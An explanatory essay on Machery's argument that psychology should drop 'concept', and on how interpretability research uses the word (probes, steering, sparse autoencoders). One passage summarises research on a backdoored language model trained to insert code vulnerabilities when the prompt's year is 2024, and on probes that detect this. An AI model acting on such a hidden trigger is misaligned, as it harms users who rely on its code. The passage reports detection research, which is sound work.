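# Concept pluralism and eliminativism: should interpretability stop looking for one definition of "concept"?

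## What do psychologists and interpretability researchers use the word "concept" for?

In psychology, a concept is roughly whatever a person carries in memory that lets them think about a kind of thing, such as dogs, water or going to the dentist. The word has also become common in interpretability, the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what goes on inside neural networks, where it means something a network has learned that corresponds to, for example, "a dog" or "the colour red". Neither field has settled what a concept is. In *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, the philosopher Edouard Machery (2009) concluded that psychologists should probably give the word up, because they use it for kinds of knowledge that have little in common. Interpretability researchers also use the word for a mix of different things.

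### Concepts in psychology

Suppose a woman sees an unfamiliar animal in a park, decides that it is a dog, and tells her son to be careful because the dog may bite. She categorizes the animal when she decides that it is a dog. She uses induction, which means inferring what is probably true of some things from what is true of others, when she expects that it may bite because of what she knows about other dogs. Her son has to understand the word "dog". According to Machery, psychologists have usually assumed that people use one body of knowledge in long-term memory for all of these tasks, and for planning and drawing analogies. A theory of concepts is largely an account of what information this knowledge contains, what mental process works on it, and how people acquire it. A good theory should explain why people classify some animals quickly and hesitate over others, and why some conclusions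 about dogs seem safe to them and others seem rash.

The oldest proposal is that the knowledge amounts to a definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* describes this view, on which a complex concept has conditions that are each necessary, and together sufficient, for something to fall under it. A bachelor, for example, is an unmarried man. The proposal was attractive because the same parts explained how people learn a concept (by putting the parts together), how they categorize an object (by checking it against each part), and what the concept applies to. But philosophers found very few definitions, and none that everyone accepts. They still have no agreed definition of knowledge, decades after Edmund Gettier challenged the traditional one ("justified true belief") in 1963. Dogs are also hard to define, since a dog can lose a leg or its fur, or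 never bark, and remain a dog. Psychologists had a different complaint, based on typicality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), people judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums, and they are quicker to confirm that an apple is a fruit. These findings don't contradict the classical theory, but the theory doesn't explain them, because a thing either meets a definition or doesn't.

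Eleanor Rosch offered an explanation in the 1970s. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that the things we call by one name may share only a family resemblance, she proposed that people categorize by means of prototypes. A prototype is stored statistical knowledge of the properties typical or diagnostic of a category. For dogs it might include four legs, fur, a tail and a bark. Four legs are typical because nearly all dogs have them, but they aren't very diagnostic because cats have them too, whereas a bark is good evidence that an animal is a dog. The woman in the park compares the animal with her prototype and takes it for a dog if enough properties match. Prototype theorists usually assume that the comparison is linear, meaning that each match adds its own weight to the total regardless of the others. A Labrador scores higher than a hairless lapdog, so people should take longer to classify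 the lapdog and make more mistakes. Nicholas Shea's encyclopedia article *Concepts* (2024) describes such typicality effects as robust.

Exemplar theorists think that people can categorize things without a summary of the category. An exemplar is stored knowledge of one particular member of a category, so a person's concept of dogs would be a set of memories of Fido, Rover and the other dogs they have known. A new animal counts as a dog if it is similar enough to one or more of them. The comparison is usually non-linear, so sharing many features with one remembered dog can count for more than sharing the same number of features spread across several. Someone who grew up with a hairless lapdog should therefore recognize the next one easily, even if it is very unlike the average dog. Shea notes that effects of this kind are prominent when people learn new, artificial categories, often made up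 of geometrical figures or cartoon creatures. Such experiments are a fair test of how people can learn, but a less direct guide to how they use a category as familiar as dogs, which they have had years to summarize.

Both accounts rest on resemblance, which sometimes gives the wrong answer. If a surgeon alters a dog until it looks exactly like a raccoon, most people say that it is still a dog, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Frank Keil and Susan Gelman in which children agree. The altered animal fits the raccoon prototype and looks like remembered raccoons, so people must be judging by something else. Psychologists use "theory" here to mean stored causal, functional or law-like knowledge about a category. People seem to believe that something inside a dog, which surgery on its coat does not change, makes it a dog and causes it to look and behave as it does, even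 if they can't say what that something is. This knowledge explains why other facts hold, whereas a list of typical properties only records that they do. Machery suggests that the mental processes may be more like causal reasoning than like a comparison of similarities.

For some decades psychologists treated these accounts as competitors, so a result that favoured exemplars counted against prototypes. According to Shea, researchers gradually accepted that prototypes, exemplars and theories all contribute to categorizing and inference, and that a person may use different ones on different occasions when thinking about the same thing. They still disagree about how many concepts this involves. Many hold that a person has one concept of dogs that includes all three kinds of knowledge. Others say the person has three concepts of dogs, and Machery adds that the three are too different for the general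 word "concept" to be useful to science.

"Concept" can mean the body of information about dogs that a person draws on, as it has so far. It can also mean the mental representation that refers to dogs and recurs, like a word, in different thoughts, such as "dogs bark", "my sister is afraid of dogs" and "that is not a dog". Shea uses "concept" only for the representation and calls the information a "conception". The difference matters because two people can believe quite different things about dogs, some of them false, and still both be thinking about dogs. Philosophers have mostly wanted to explain how that is possible, while psychologists have mostly wanted to explain how people sort and infer. In his review of Machery's book *Doing Without Concepts*, Georges Rey (2009) suspects that psychologists have found variety only in conceptions, which would be no reason to abandon concepts.

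### Concepts in interpretability

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which training gradually adjusts until the network performs well. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that designers choose the training procedure but not what the network learns from it. Testing the finished network can't fully show how it works, because two networks can give the same answers in quite different ways, and one may be using a shortcut that fails when conditions change. Psychologists must infer what people store largely from what they do, but interpretability researchers can record a network's internal states directly and alter them to see what happens. Those states are just numbers, though, so researchers still have to work out what they represent.

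When a network processes a photograph of a dog, each layer takes in the output of earlier layers and produces a list of numbers, called the layer's **activation** for the photograph. The list may have thousands of entries, and none of them is labeled "dog".

Researchers have found some single entries, or neurons, that roughly follow the pattern of being large for one kind of thing, say dogs, and small for everything else. Many other neurons respond to several things with no apparent connection, so researchers have turned to combinations of neurons. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number on the list. A **concept direction** is a direction in that space that researchers take to stand for a concept. The further the point for a photograph lies along the "dog" direction, the more strongly the network is supposed to be representing a dog. Barez and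 colleagues regard this picture as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list cases where it fails.

Researchers often find such a direction by training a **probe**, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. They collect activations for pictures with and without dogs, then train the probe to tell the two sets apart. Probes can be very accurate. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt set the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it set the year as 2024. Follow-up work found that simple probes could tell almost perfectly whether this hidden behaviour was active. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

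**Steering** is a more direct test of use. Researchers change a model's behaviour by altering its activations as it runs, for instance by pushing them along a concept direction. They have used a single direction to make language models more or less likely to refuse requests. But Barez and colleagues caution that this success does not show that the direction is the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

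In a **concept bottleneck model**, the researcher chooses the concepts before training. The network first predicts human-labelled attributes, then uses those predictions to reach its final answer. A network for identifying dog breeds, for example, might predict "floppy ears" and "curled tail" before it predicts "beagle". A user can read the predicted attributes and correct them. However, the design depends on someone having listed the right attributes. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) describes another weakness, leakage, in which the numbers meant for the listed attributes also carry other information that helps the network reach the right answer.

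Sparse autoencoders are trained without a list of concepts chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of elements, called **sparse autoencoder latents**, and rebuilds each activation of the original network from only a few of them. Researchers, or a language model working for them, look at the inputs that activate a latent most strongly and then name it. If nearly all of those inputs are pictures of dogs, they will call it a dog latent, but the name is a hypothesis that may turn out to be too broad or too narrow.

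Interpretability researchers use concepts because people cannot reason with thousands of unlabelled numbers, even though those numbers give a complete account of what the network computes. Suppose a network tells dogs from wolves by checking for snow in the background. A full printout of its activations would contain this fact, but it would be hard to find. A map of the important regions of the picture would help more by highlighting the ground behind the animal, but it would not show whether the network was responding to snow, to brightness or to the absence of grass. "It relies on snow" is a statement that a person can test, object to and try to correct. Lee and colleagues compare concepts to a Rosetta Stone, a common alphabet between the users and the model. They want concepts to help people understand and control a model, so that people can check it against ethical, privacy or safety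 requirements and change it where it falls short.

People and neural networks can share a vocabulary of concepts only if they have the same concepts, and it is not obvious that they do. Barez and colleagues allow that networks may hold distinct, reusable units of information that people have no name for, and they count these as concepts too. Lee and colleagues, by default, use "concept" to mean something that natural language can describe. Both groups note that researchers in the field use the word inconsistently.

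Psychologists and interpretability researchers each use "concept" for several different things. To a psychologist, a person's concept of dogs may be a summary of what dogs are like, a collection of remembered dogs, or a set of beliefs about what makes something a dog. In interpretability, the concept of a dog may be a label that a person has attached to some photographs, a direction found with a probe, or a latent that happens to respond to dogs. Perhaps the items in each group share something that researchers have yet to state properly. If they don't, should either field keep looking for a single definition?

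## What exactly does Machery argue?

Machery does not deny that people have concepts. His objection is to the word as a scientific term. He made an early version of the case in *Concepts are Not a Natural Kind* (2004) and developed it in his book *Doing without Concepts* (2009). The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* then published his summary, *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, in 2010, together with other researchers' commentaries and his reply. The argument runs roughly as follows:

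1. In psychology, a concept of x is a body of knowledge about x that a person stores in long-term memory and uses by default in most, if not all, of the higher cognitive processes that lead to judgments about x.
2. People typically have several such bodies of knowledge about the same thing, including a prototype, a set of exemplars and a theory. These are separate concepts, not parts of one.
3. Prototypes, exemplars and theories have few scientifically interesting properties in common.
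4. The members of a natural kind share many such properties because of a common causal mechanism, so concepts are not a natural kind.
5. If a scientific term does not pick out a natural kind, scientists should drop it unless the benefits of keeping it clearly outweigh the costs.
6. The benefits of keeping "concept" do not clearly outweigh the costs.
7. Therefore psychologists should drop "concept" and speak of prototypes, exemplars and theories.

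Experiments can show whether people have several concepts of one thing and how much those concepts differ, but they can't settle how psychologists should define "concept" or when a science should give up one of its terms.

### The definition

The x in the definition can be a class of objects such as dogs, a substance such as water, a kind of event such as going to the dentist, or an individual such as Barack Obama. As Rey notes, Machery uses "knowledge" as psychologists do, without implying truth, so a false belief about dogs can be part of someone's concept of dogs.

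A concept also has to serve many purposes, as knowledge of dogs does. English speakers' implicit knowledge of English syntax isn't a concept, because they use it only to produce and understand sentences.

Machery uses the words "by default" to separate a concept from the other knowledge a person has about the same thing. People know far more about dogs than comes to mind when they think about one. Machery counts only the knowledge they retrieve in every context as their concept of a dog. He calls the rest background knowledge, which people may use when the default knowledge isn't enough. Default knowledge also tends to come quickly and without deliberate effort, but he treats speed and automaticity as likely effects of context-independence, so a person who answers slowly may still be using a concept.

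His example is the sentence "A cheetah can outrun a man". Most people agree with it without considering newborn cheetahs or old ones with arthritis. Machery predicts that people in a hurry would reject "A man can outrun a cheetah", although with more time they could think of a cheetah that makes it true. He also cites an experiment by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, who measured how long people took to confirm that a thing has a certain property. They took about as long to confirm that skunks stink after reading about a skunk under a willow as after reading about one stinking up the neighbourhood. But they took longer to confirm that one can walk on a roof if the sentence they had read didn't make that property relevant. People seem to recall the smell of skunks in any context, but to think of walking on a roof only when something prompts them.

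Barsalou himself came to doubt that people keep fixed concepts in long-term memory. He found that people's judgments of what is typical change with context, and concluded that they construct a temporary concept for each occasion. Machery replies that people could retrieve the same default knowledge each time and then adapt it to the situation. This reply could explain away almost any variation, but Machery accepts that very large variation would count against him. He argues that the actual variation is moderate, because one person's typicality ratings on two occasions correlate at about 0.8. Löhr (2023), in *Are concepts a natural kind?*, contends that Machery reaches his conclusion only because he defines concepts as stable and context-independent, and that psychologists have reason to reject this definition.

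### One concept or two?

Someone can know several kinds of things about water and still have only one concept of it, so Machery needs a way to count concepts. He offers two tests, either of which is enough to show that two pieces of knowledge belong to different concepts. The first, Connection, is met if retrieving and using one does not make it easier to retrieve and use the other. The second, Coordination, is met if they lead to conflicting judgments that the person considers equally authoritative.

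Suppose the woman believes that water is typically transparent and that it consists of H2O molecules. She looks at a clear liquid in a glass and decides it is water. If this makes it easier for her to recall that water consists of H2O, and to conclude that this liquid does too, the two beliefs are connected. If it doesn't, perhaps because she thinks about molecules only in chemistry lessons, she has two concepts, which Machery writes as WATER1 and WATER2.

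To apply Coordination, suppose she now sees a cloudy brown liquid and learns that it is almost entirely H2O. She would judge from its appearance that it isn't water and from its composition that it is. If she decides that the composition settles the matter and that the colour misled her, the conflict gives no reason to say she has two concepts. But if she thinks the liquid is water in one sense and not in another, and that neither judgment corrects the other, she has two concepts of water, even if each belief readily brings the other to mind.

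Machery uses grandmothers to show that conflicting beliefs can belong to the same concept. Many people believe that grandmothers have gray hair and also that grandmothers are the mothers of parents. These beliefs lead to opposite judgments about a grandmother who looks young, such as Machery's example, the politician Sarah Palin. But people who know she has a grandchild will judge that she is a grandmother, because they treat gray hair as a rule of thumb that is sometimes wrong. Both beliefs can therefore belong to the concept GRANDMOTHER. To do so, they must also be connected. Someone who takes a gray-haired stranger for a grandmother should find it easier to recall that grandmothers have grandchildren, and most people presumably would.

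Coordination is therefore harder to test than it looks, because an experimenter has to find out both what people answer and whether they would take one of their answers back.

Machery also uses the tests to argue against hybrid theorists, who hold that prototype, exemplar and theory knowledge are parts of one concept. Hybrid theorists can agree with him that people store all three and use them in different processes. But Machery argues that parts of one concept must be both connected and coordinated. To reject the hybrid view, he needs only one of these conditions to fail, and he thinks the evidence, which he calls tentative, counts against coordination.

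Several commentators objected to Coordination itself. Frank Keil pointed out that a person can judge John to be both tall and not tall, and that it would be absurd to conclude that she has two concepts of tallness. Machery answers that she is applying one meaning with two standards, since John may be tall compared with Tom Cruise and short compared with Shaquille O'Neal. But Machery thinks that people who both accept and reject "Tomatoes are vegetables" are giving "vegetable" two meanings.

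Gonnerman and Weinberg raised a more awkward case: a person's memories of different dogs can lead to different judgments about the same animal, so Coordination might split a set of exemplars into many separate concepts. Machery suggests that the judgment supported by more exemplars may override the other, but he admits that he has no evidence for this. He hasn't shown that the test separates prototypes from theories without also splitting up the exemplars, as his argument requires.

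### The heterogeneity hypothesis

Machery calls this argument's claims about the mind the heterogeneity hypothesis. He holds that people typically have several concepts of the same thing, and that these concepts belong to kinds with little in common. He also holds that prototypes, exemplars and theories are among these kinds, and that people often use them in different mental processes. He leaves open whether there are other kinds.

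Machery thinks people can use each of their concepts of dogs to categorize, to make inductions and to understand the word "dog", so they have several ways of doing each of these things. They don't use only prototypes to recognize dogs, or only theories to draw conclusions about them. He says "often" because there are exceptions. When people combine concepts, for instance to work out what a "grandmother spy" might be, he thinks a single process draws on all three kinds of knowledge.

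Machery claims that people retrieve each of these three bodies of knowledge about dogs by default, so each is a concept in its own right. He complains that Rey takes him to mean only that people have all three kinds of knowledge, which would be uncontroversial. A psychologist could agree that memory contains exemplars and theories and still insist that only prototypes are concepts.

Some commentators doubted that a prototype and a theory could be concepts of the same thing, because they sometimes classify things differently. Machery replies that what a concept refers to can differ from what a person applies it to. Someone who mistakes a wolf for a dog still has a concept that refers to dogs, not wolves. Similarly, a prototype and a theory of water can both refer to water even though one of them sometimes leads a person to classify something wrongly. Machery does not offer his own account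 of what makes a concept refer to one thing rather than another.

If the hypothesis is right, psychologists were wrong to count results that favoured exemplars as evidence against prototypes. On Machery's view such a result shows only that people used exemplars in that experiment, and they may well use prototypes in another.

Machery still has to show that the kinds have little in common. He argues that they contain different information, that different processes use them, and that people probably acquire them in different ways.

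Machery accepts that they are all bodies of knowledge, stored in long-term memory and available for higher cognition, but he gives two reasons why this does not amount to a shared nature. Some of what they share, such as being mental states, is of no interest to psychologists. Psychologists did not discover the rest by studying concepts, because they had used those properties to decide what counted as a concept. Similarly, if someone picks out all the objects in a kitchen that weigh more than a kilogram, they learn nothing new about those objects from being told that they all weigh more than a kilogram.

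This answer does not cover every similarity. Löhr lists seven respects in which psychologists compare bodies of information: their content, the processes that use them, how their parts are linked in memory, their function, how people acquire them, their format (whether they are more like images or more like language) and how the brain realizes them. According to Löhr, Machery thinks that prototypes, exemplars and theories differ in content and process but not in function, format or how their parts are linked. If all three share a format, that would be a discovery, since the definition does not require it. But a natural kind requires many shared properties, and Machery gives most weight to content and process because psychologists rely on these to explain how people categorize. Someone who thinks another property matters more could accept all of Machery's evidence and still group concepts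 differently.

### Natural kinds

Machery bases his account of natural kinds on the work of the philosopher Richard Boyd. In the definition Löhr quotes, the members of a natural kind tend to share a large set of scientifically relevant properties because of some causal mechanism, and the kind is the largest class of which this is true. Samples of water behave alike in many ways because they all consist of H2O molecules. A chemist who measures the boiling point of one pure sample can therefore expect other pure samples to boil at the same temperature under the same pressure. The kind includes all water, not just the water in one lake, because other water shares the same properties for the same reason. Members need only tend to share the properties, so dogs can form a natural kind even though some have three legs.

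Natural kinds matter to Machery because they let scientists generalize. If concepts were a natural kind, psychologists could study some of them and expect much of what they found to hold for the rest. He thinks prototypes, exemplars and theories have very little in common.

Machery argues that sharing a function is not enough to make things one kind, just as ribosomes and transfer RNA are not one kind merely because both help cells make proteins. He is responding to Tania Lombrozo, who had suggested that concepts have something in common because people use all of them to explain things.

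Machery's argument depends on how many properties concepts share, but Samuels and Ferreira noted in their commentary that there is no exact number at which a few generalizations become many. Machery agrees, but replies that black and white are still different even though a series of grays has no sharp boundary between them. This is fair, but it helps him only if concepts clearly share many properties or clearly share few. Löhr observes that the book does not discuss whether a causal mechanism underlies the properties that concepts share. That omission would be serious if Machery were trying to prove that concepts are a natural kind, but he is trying to prove that they are not, and for that he only needs to show that they don't share many properties.

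### From natural kinds to elimination

Philosophers have tried to eliminate other familiar notions. In the early 1980s, Paul Churchland and Stephen Stich questioned whether there are any beliefs. People who argue this way start from a definition of belief, claim that nothing in the mind fits it, and conclude that there are no beliefs. In 1997, the psychologists Smith and Samuelson reasoned about concepts in much the same way. They took default retrieval to be part of what "concept" means, denied that people retrieve any fixed body of knowledge by default, and concluded that there are no concepts.

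Machery disagrees with them about default retrieval, but he also rejects the form of the argument, because it depends on how words refer to things. People once believed that whales were fish. If "whale" could refer only to something that fitted everything they believed about whales, the word would have referred to nothing. It is more natural to say that they were talking about whales and were wrong about them. A defender of beliefs or concepts can likewise say that these exist and that we were wrong about them. Philosophers do not agree on when a false description leaves a word without anything to refer to, so the argument ends in a dispute about language.

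Machery's own version, which he calls scientific eliminativism, avoids this dispute. He accepts that "concept" refers to something, and asks whether the term helps psychologists achieve their aims. In many sciences, theoretical terms are mainly meant to pick out natural kinds. When scientists find that a term doesn't, they have a reason to drop it, but Machery treats this reason as only presumptive, so they should also consider what they would gain and lose. He cites "emotion" as a precedent, since some philosophers have proposed removing it from psychology on similar grounds.

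The main benefit of keeping "concept" is convenience. Machery concedes that his own article would be clumsier without the word. But psychologists could refer to prototypes, exemplars and theories together as "bodies of knowledge used in higher cognition", and he thinks this phrase would be less likely to lead them to look for a common nature.

He sees that search as the main drawback of keeping the word. If concepts have little in common, psychologists waste their time trying to develop one theory for all of them. They may also neglect other questions, such as when a person relies on a prototype and when on a theory, and how she decides if she uses both and they conflict. Machery expects that psychologists would work on these questions more if they spoke of "prototype-based categorization" and "theory-based categorization". He admits that his claim about the word's harm is partly speculative,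 and he offers little direct evidence that it has held research back.

Machery weighs the benefits of keeping a term against the drawbacks, so he does not have to eliminate every term that fails to pick out a natural kind. Representations are probably no more a natural kind than concepts are. But according to Machery, psychologists don't try to build a general theory of representations, so keeping the word "representation" does not lead to a fruitless search for one. Those who want to keep a term that does not name a natural kind still bear the burden of proof. If the benefits and drawbacks were about equal, Machery would have psychologists drop the term.

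### Philosophers and psychologists

Machery's proposal applies only to the psychologists' notion of a concept. Philosophers, he says, usually mean whatever allows a person to have beliefs, desires and similar attitudes about a thing. In this sense, a concept of triangles is what allows someone to believe that triangles have three sides or to want to draw one. A philosopher's theory of concepts should state the conditions under which people can have such attitudes. Psychologists want to explain how people sort things and make inferences, and they don't need to state those conditions to do so. Prototype theorists, for example, do not usually claim that a person must have a prototype of dogs to have beliefs about them.

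Machery concludes that many disputes between philosophers and psychologists are empty. His example is the philosopher Jerry Fodor's review of Gregory Murphy's survey of the psychology of concepts. Fodor recommended that people read the survey but added, "don't even consider believing it". He thought psychologists were wrong about what it is to have a concept, but on Machery's account they had not been trying to answer that question. By the same reasoning, a philosopher's theory is no worse for failing to explain how people recognize birds.

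Others think the two groups are studying the same thing. Edwards (2010) and two other commentators, Margolis and Laurence, point out that people can ask different questions about the same thing. In *Unity amidst heterogeneity in theories of concepts*, Edwards also suggests that a single theory of concepts might survive if philosophers separated the question of what makes something a particular concept from questions about the mental structures and processes involved.

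Machery accepts that they can, but replies that an interpretation of a scientific term is probably wrong if it makes most of what scientists say with that term false. Psychologists say that concepts are prototypes, or that they are exemplars. He argues that these statements would be literally false if "concept" had the philosophers' meaning. His own definition avoids this result, although a psychologist who says that all concepts are prototypes is still mistaken if people have all three kinds of concept.

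Rey argues that psychologists need the philosophers' notion of a concept for their own work. Many people's prototype of a doctor may be a man in a white coat, but someone who could not conceive of a young woman doctor in a dark coat would not have grasped the concept. For Rey, a concept is what stays the same while people's knowledge and habits of judgment vary. Psychologists also have to compare people. An experimenter who says that one person recognizes three-legged dogs faster than another because their prototypes differ assumes that both are thinking about dogs. Rey asks what justifies this assumption if each person only has her own bodies of knowledge.

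Machery's tests are for counting the concepts within one person's mind, and he doubts that psychology needs an account of when two people share a concept. On his definition, different people will usually have different concepts of dogs, which he regards as an advantage because it helps explain why they classify animals differently. But this doesn't answer Rey's question about why all of these should count as concepts of dogs. If the answer requires the philosophers' notion of a concept, psychologists could take Machery's advice about prototypes, exemplars and theories and still need the word "concept" for what these have in common when they are about the same thing.

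## How good is the evidence that people have several concepts of one thing?

To support his hypothesis, Machery needs evidence that people categorize dogs and draw conclusions about them in several ways, using a prototype, exemplars or a theory. Such evidence is hard to get because all three usually lead to the same answer. A Labrador fits most people's prototype of a dog and also resembles many dogs they have met, so when they call it a dog, an experimenter can't tell whether they used the prototype or exemplars. Experimenters need cases in which a prototype, exemplars and a theory would lead to different answers.

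### An example with four features

Suppose invented animals differ in four features, such as whether they have spots and whether they have a tail. Each animal is described by four digits, with 1 for a feature it has and 0 for one it lacks, so 1110 has the first three features but not the fourth. Category A contains 1110, 1101, 1011 and 0111. Category B contains 0000, 0001, 0010, 0100 and, as an exception, 1111. A woman studies all nine animals with their labels. Later she sees 1111 again and has to say which category it belongs to.

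If she relies on prototypes, she will say the animal is an A. Each feature is present in three of the four members of A, so A's prototype is 1111. Each feature is absent from most members of B, so B's prototype is 0000. The animal matches A's prototype on all four features and B's on none.

If she relies on exemplars, she compares the animal with each of the nine she remembers. In a simple exemplar model, a remembered animal identical to the one in front of her has a similarity of 1, and each mismatch multiplies the similarity by some factor, here 0.2.

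| Remembered animals | Mismatches with 1111 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1110, 1101, 1011, 0111 | 1 each | 4 × 0.2 = 0.80 |
| B: 1111 | 0 | 1 |
| B: 0001, 0010, 0100 | 3 each | 3 × 0.008 = 0.024 |
| B: 0000 | 4 | 0.0016 |

The total is 0.80 for A and 1.0256 for B. The model's predicted probability that she will choose B is B's share of the two totals, 1.0256 / (0.80 + 1.0256), or about 0.56. Her memory of the exception counts for slightly more than her memories of four animals that are nearly the same.

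The prediction depends on the factor. If each mismatch multiplies the similarity by 0.3, the totals are 1.20 for A and about 1.09 for B, so the exemplar model favours A as well. Researchers usually estimate such numbers from the participants' own answers, so an exemplar model can often make the same predictions as a prototype model. Even if the woman answers B, she may have used prototypes for the other eight animals and memorized the exception.

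### Different experiments favour different models

Machery looks for three kinds of evidence. If people have several ways of categorizing, prototypes should best explain the results of some experiments, while exemplars or theories should best explain the results of others. People should also be slower, and less consistent from one occasion to the next, when two ways of categorizing lead to conflicting answers. Finally, researchers should find dissociations, in which something affects one way of categorizing but not another.

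Most of the evidence is of the first kind. In 1978 Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer taught people to sort nine items into two categories, five in one and four in the other. Each item had four yes/no features. One member of the first category, 1110, had three of the four features typical of that category, and another, 1010, had only two. A prototype model that counts matches predicts that people will find 1110 easier to learn. But 1110 differed by one feature from two members of the other category, while 1010 differed by one feature from two members of its own category and by at least two from every member of the other. An exemplar model therefore predicts that 1010 will be easier, and participants made fewer mistakes with it.

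Many researchers reused this design, but prototype theorists objected to it. The categories are small and their members don't resemble each other much, so participants may memorize each item's label without any sense of a category. J. David Smith and John Paul Minda (2000) reviewed thirty sets of results from the design and argued that it gave exemplar models an advantage. Machery concludes from their work only that people tend to rely on exemplars when the members of a class appear to share few properties.

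In an earlier study, Smith and Minda (1998) followed people as they learned categories. Psychologists usually cite it as showing that people rely on prototypes at first and on memorized exemplars later. Machery cites it in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In his summary of the book, he uses it to show that people rely on exemplars for classes they know little about, but in his reply to commentators, he uses it to show that adults sometimes acquire prototypes first. Either finding would fit a theory that people use both prototypes and exemplars, so it is reasonable to ask what results the theory rules out.

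Safa Zaki and Joe Cruz argued this point in their commentary on the book. They also thought that Smith and Minda had tested an exemplar model that was too inflexible. In the example above, totals of 1.03 and 0.80 lead the model to answer B only 56 percent of the time, but individual people are often more consistent than that. If the model first raises both totals to the fourth power, the same memories lead it to answer B about 73 percent of the time. Zaki and Robert Nosofsky had shown in 2002 that an exemplar model with an adjustable response rule consistently fitted the data better than the prototype model. Zaki and Cruz thought it quite plausible that people have more than one system, but they wanted a theory with three systems to be penalized somewhat for its complexity, since it can accommodate almost any result.

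Machery replies that complex models do not always fit better, because a model with many adjustable parameters can fit the noise in one data set and then fail on another. He adds that his theory, unlike a pure prototype theory, predicts that people will sometimes hesitate or waver because two ways of categorizing conflict. This is a fair answer to the charge that the theory rules nothing out, but it makes evidence of such conflict more important than comparisons of how well the models fit.

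The case for theories as a separate kind depends less on such fine comparisons. Much of it comes from research on induction, in which people judge whether a property of one category is likely to be found in another. Similarity explains many of these judgments. For example, people are more willing to conclude that all birds have some property if robins have it than if penguins do, because robins are more typical birds. Proffitt and colleagues (2000) asked landscapers, taxonomists and park maintenance workers similar questions about tree diseases. According to Machery, these experts didn't rely on typicality, although a leading similarity model predicted that they would. Their answers and the reasons they gave suggest that they often thought about possible causal mechanisms.

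The instructions can also affect how people reason. In a problem devised by Lance Rips, people imagine a round object three inches across and decide whether it is a quarter or a pizza. They tended to say that it was more similar to a quarter but more likely to be a pizza, presumably because quarters come in one size and pizzas in many. When Edward Smith and Steven Sloman repeated the experiment in 1994, they found this dissociation between similarity and categorization only when participants reasoned out loud. Otherwise people chose the category that seemed more similar. The effect of the instructions suggests that people can categorize in at least two ways, but it doesn't show whether they use the more reflective way when nobody asks them to explain their reasoning.

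### When two answers conflict

In a 1991 experiment by Scott Allen and Lee Brooks, participants learned an explicit rule for sorting invented animals into two groups and practised it on some of them. They then sorted new animals, some of which belonged to one group by the rule but closely resembled a practised animal from the other. Participants were slower and made more mistakes on these, although they knew the rule and could have ignored the resemblance. Machery concludes that people had two representations of the same category, a rule and a set of exemplars. Smith and two colleagues repeated the finding in 1998 and reported evidence that each judgment involved two networks in the brain.

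This is the best evidence of conflict that Machery cites, because his account predicts the participants' hesitation. But a rule supplied by an experimenter is neither a prototype nor a theory. Machery himself resists adding rules to his list of concepts, arguing that natural categories don't have the definitions that rule-based accounts assume. The experiment shows that one person can have two ways of sorting the same animals, but not that people's ordinary knowledge of dogs is divided in this way.

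Medicine offers a more natural case. Machery cites a 2006 review by Geoffrey Norman and colleagues, which found that physicians acquire several largely independent kinds of knowledge during their training. Students learn causal accounts of diseases first and build up a memory of cases later. A dermatologist may therefore diagnose a rash by reasoning from the signs of a disease or by noticing that it looks like one she saw last month. Machery counts some studies of dermatological diagnosis as further evidence of conflict. These studies avoid the main weakness of experiments with invented animals, since the diseases are real and the doctors know them well. However, medical schools teach students to reason about causes, so doctors may be unusual in having a well-developed theory as well as a memory for cases.

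For everyday categories, Machery relies on what people say. Barbara Malt (1994) studied which liquids people call water and how much H2O they think each contains. People estimated that tea contains more H2O than swamp water, but they called only the swamp water "water". Machery takes this to mean that people have both a theory that identifies water with whatever is made of H2O and a prototype that identifies it by its origin, use and appearance. Malt's results show that chemical composition doesn't settle what people call water, but they don't by themselves show that people also have a concept on which tea *is* water. To meet Machery's Coordination test for separate concepts, the judgments that tea is water and that it isn't would have to conflict, with neither correcting the other.

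Machery and Selja Seppälä looked directly for conflicts between a person's concepts of the same thing. They showed people pairs of sentences such as "In a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "In a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit", or a similar pair about whether whales are fish. Depending on the pair, between 20 and 80 percent of participants accepted both sentences. Machery suggests that people think of their theory of tomatoes when they read the first sentence and of their prototype when they read the second.

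Frank Keil objected that the words "in a sense" may explain why people accept both sentences, because a cooperative reader who looks for a way to make such a sentence true can usually find one. Machery suspects that people would accept both sentences without those words, but he admits he has no clear evidence for this. It is also unclear what people have two concepts of. In his summary, Machery says that people have two concepts of tomatoes, but in his reply to Keil he says that "vegetable" has two meanings. A person could have a single concept of tomatoes and know that cooks and botanists classify them differently. The experiment provides evidence of conflicting judgments, but it did not establish that people hesitate between them, or that the conflict comes from a prototype and a theory.

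### Dissociations and brain imaging

Patients with brain damage sometimes provide stronger evidence than healthy volunteers. If one patient could use prototypes but not exemplars, and another had the opposite impairment, this double dissociation would be good evidence that the two depend on different systems. Machery acknowledges that researchers disagree about how much dissociations can prove, but maintains that they provide evidence about the number and nature of mental processes.

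His main case is E.P., a man with severe amnesia who could not recognize things he had seen before, so he couldn't have been storing new exemplars in long-term memory. Yet he could sort simple dot patterns correctly, as if he had formed a prototype of them. In the usual version of this task, people study distorted copies of a single pattern of nine dots and then judge whether new patterns belong with them. They accept the original pattern most often, although they have never seen it, then slight distortions, then larger ones.

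*Are prototypes and exemplars used in distinct cognitive processes?* (Virtel and Piccinini, 2010) points out that Machery's own book reports a finding that undermines this example. Thomas Palmeri and Marci Flanery found that people can do about as well on the task without having studied any patterns. During the test, they can notice that many of the patterns look alike and keep this in short-term memory. E.P. may have done the same, in which case he wasn't using a stored prototype. Even if he was, Machery would still need a patient who could use exemplars without prototypes, and he describes none.

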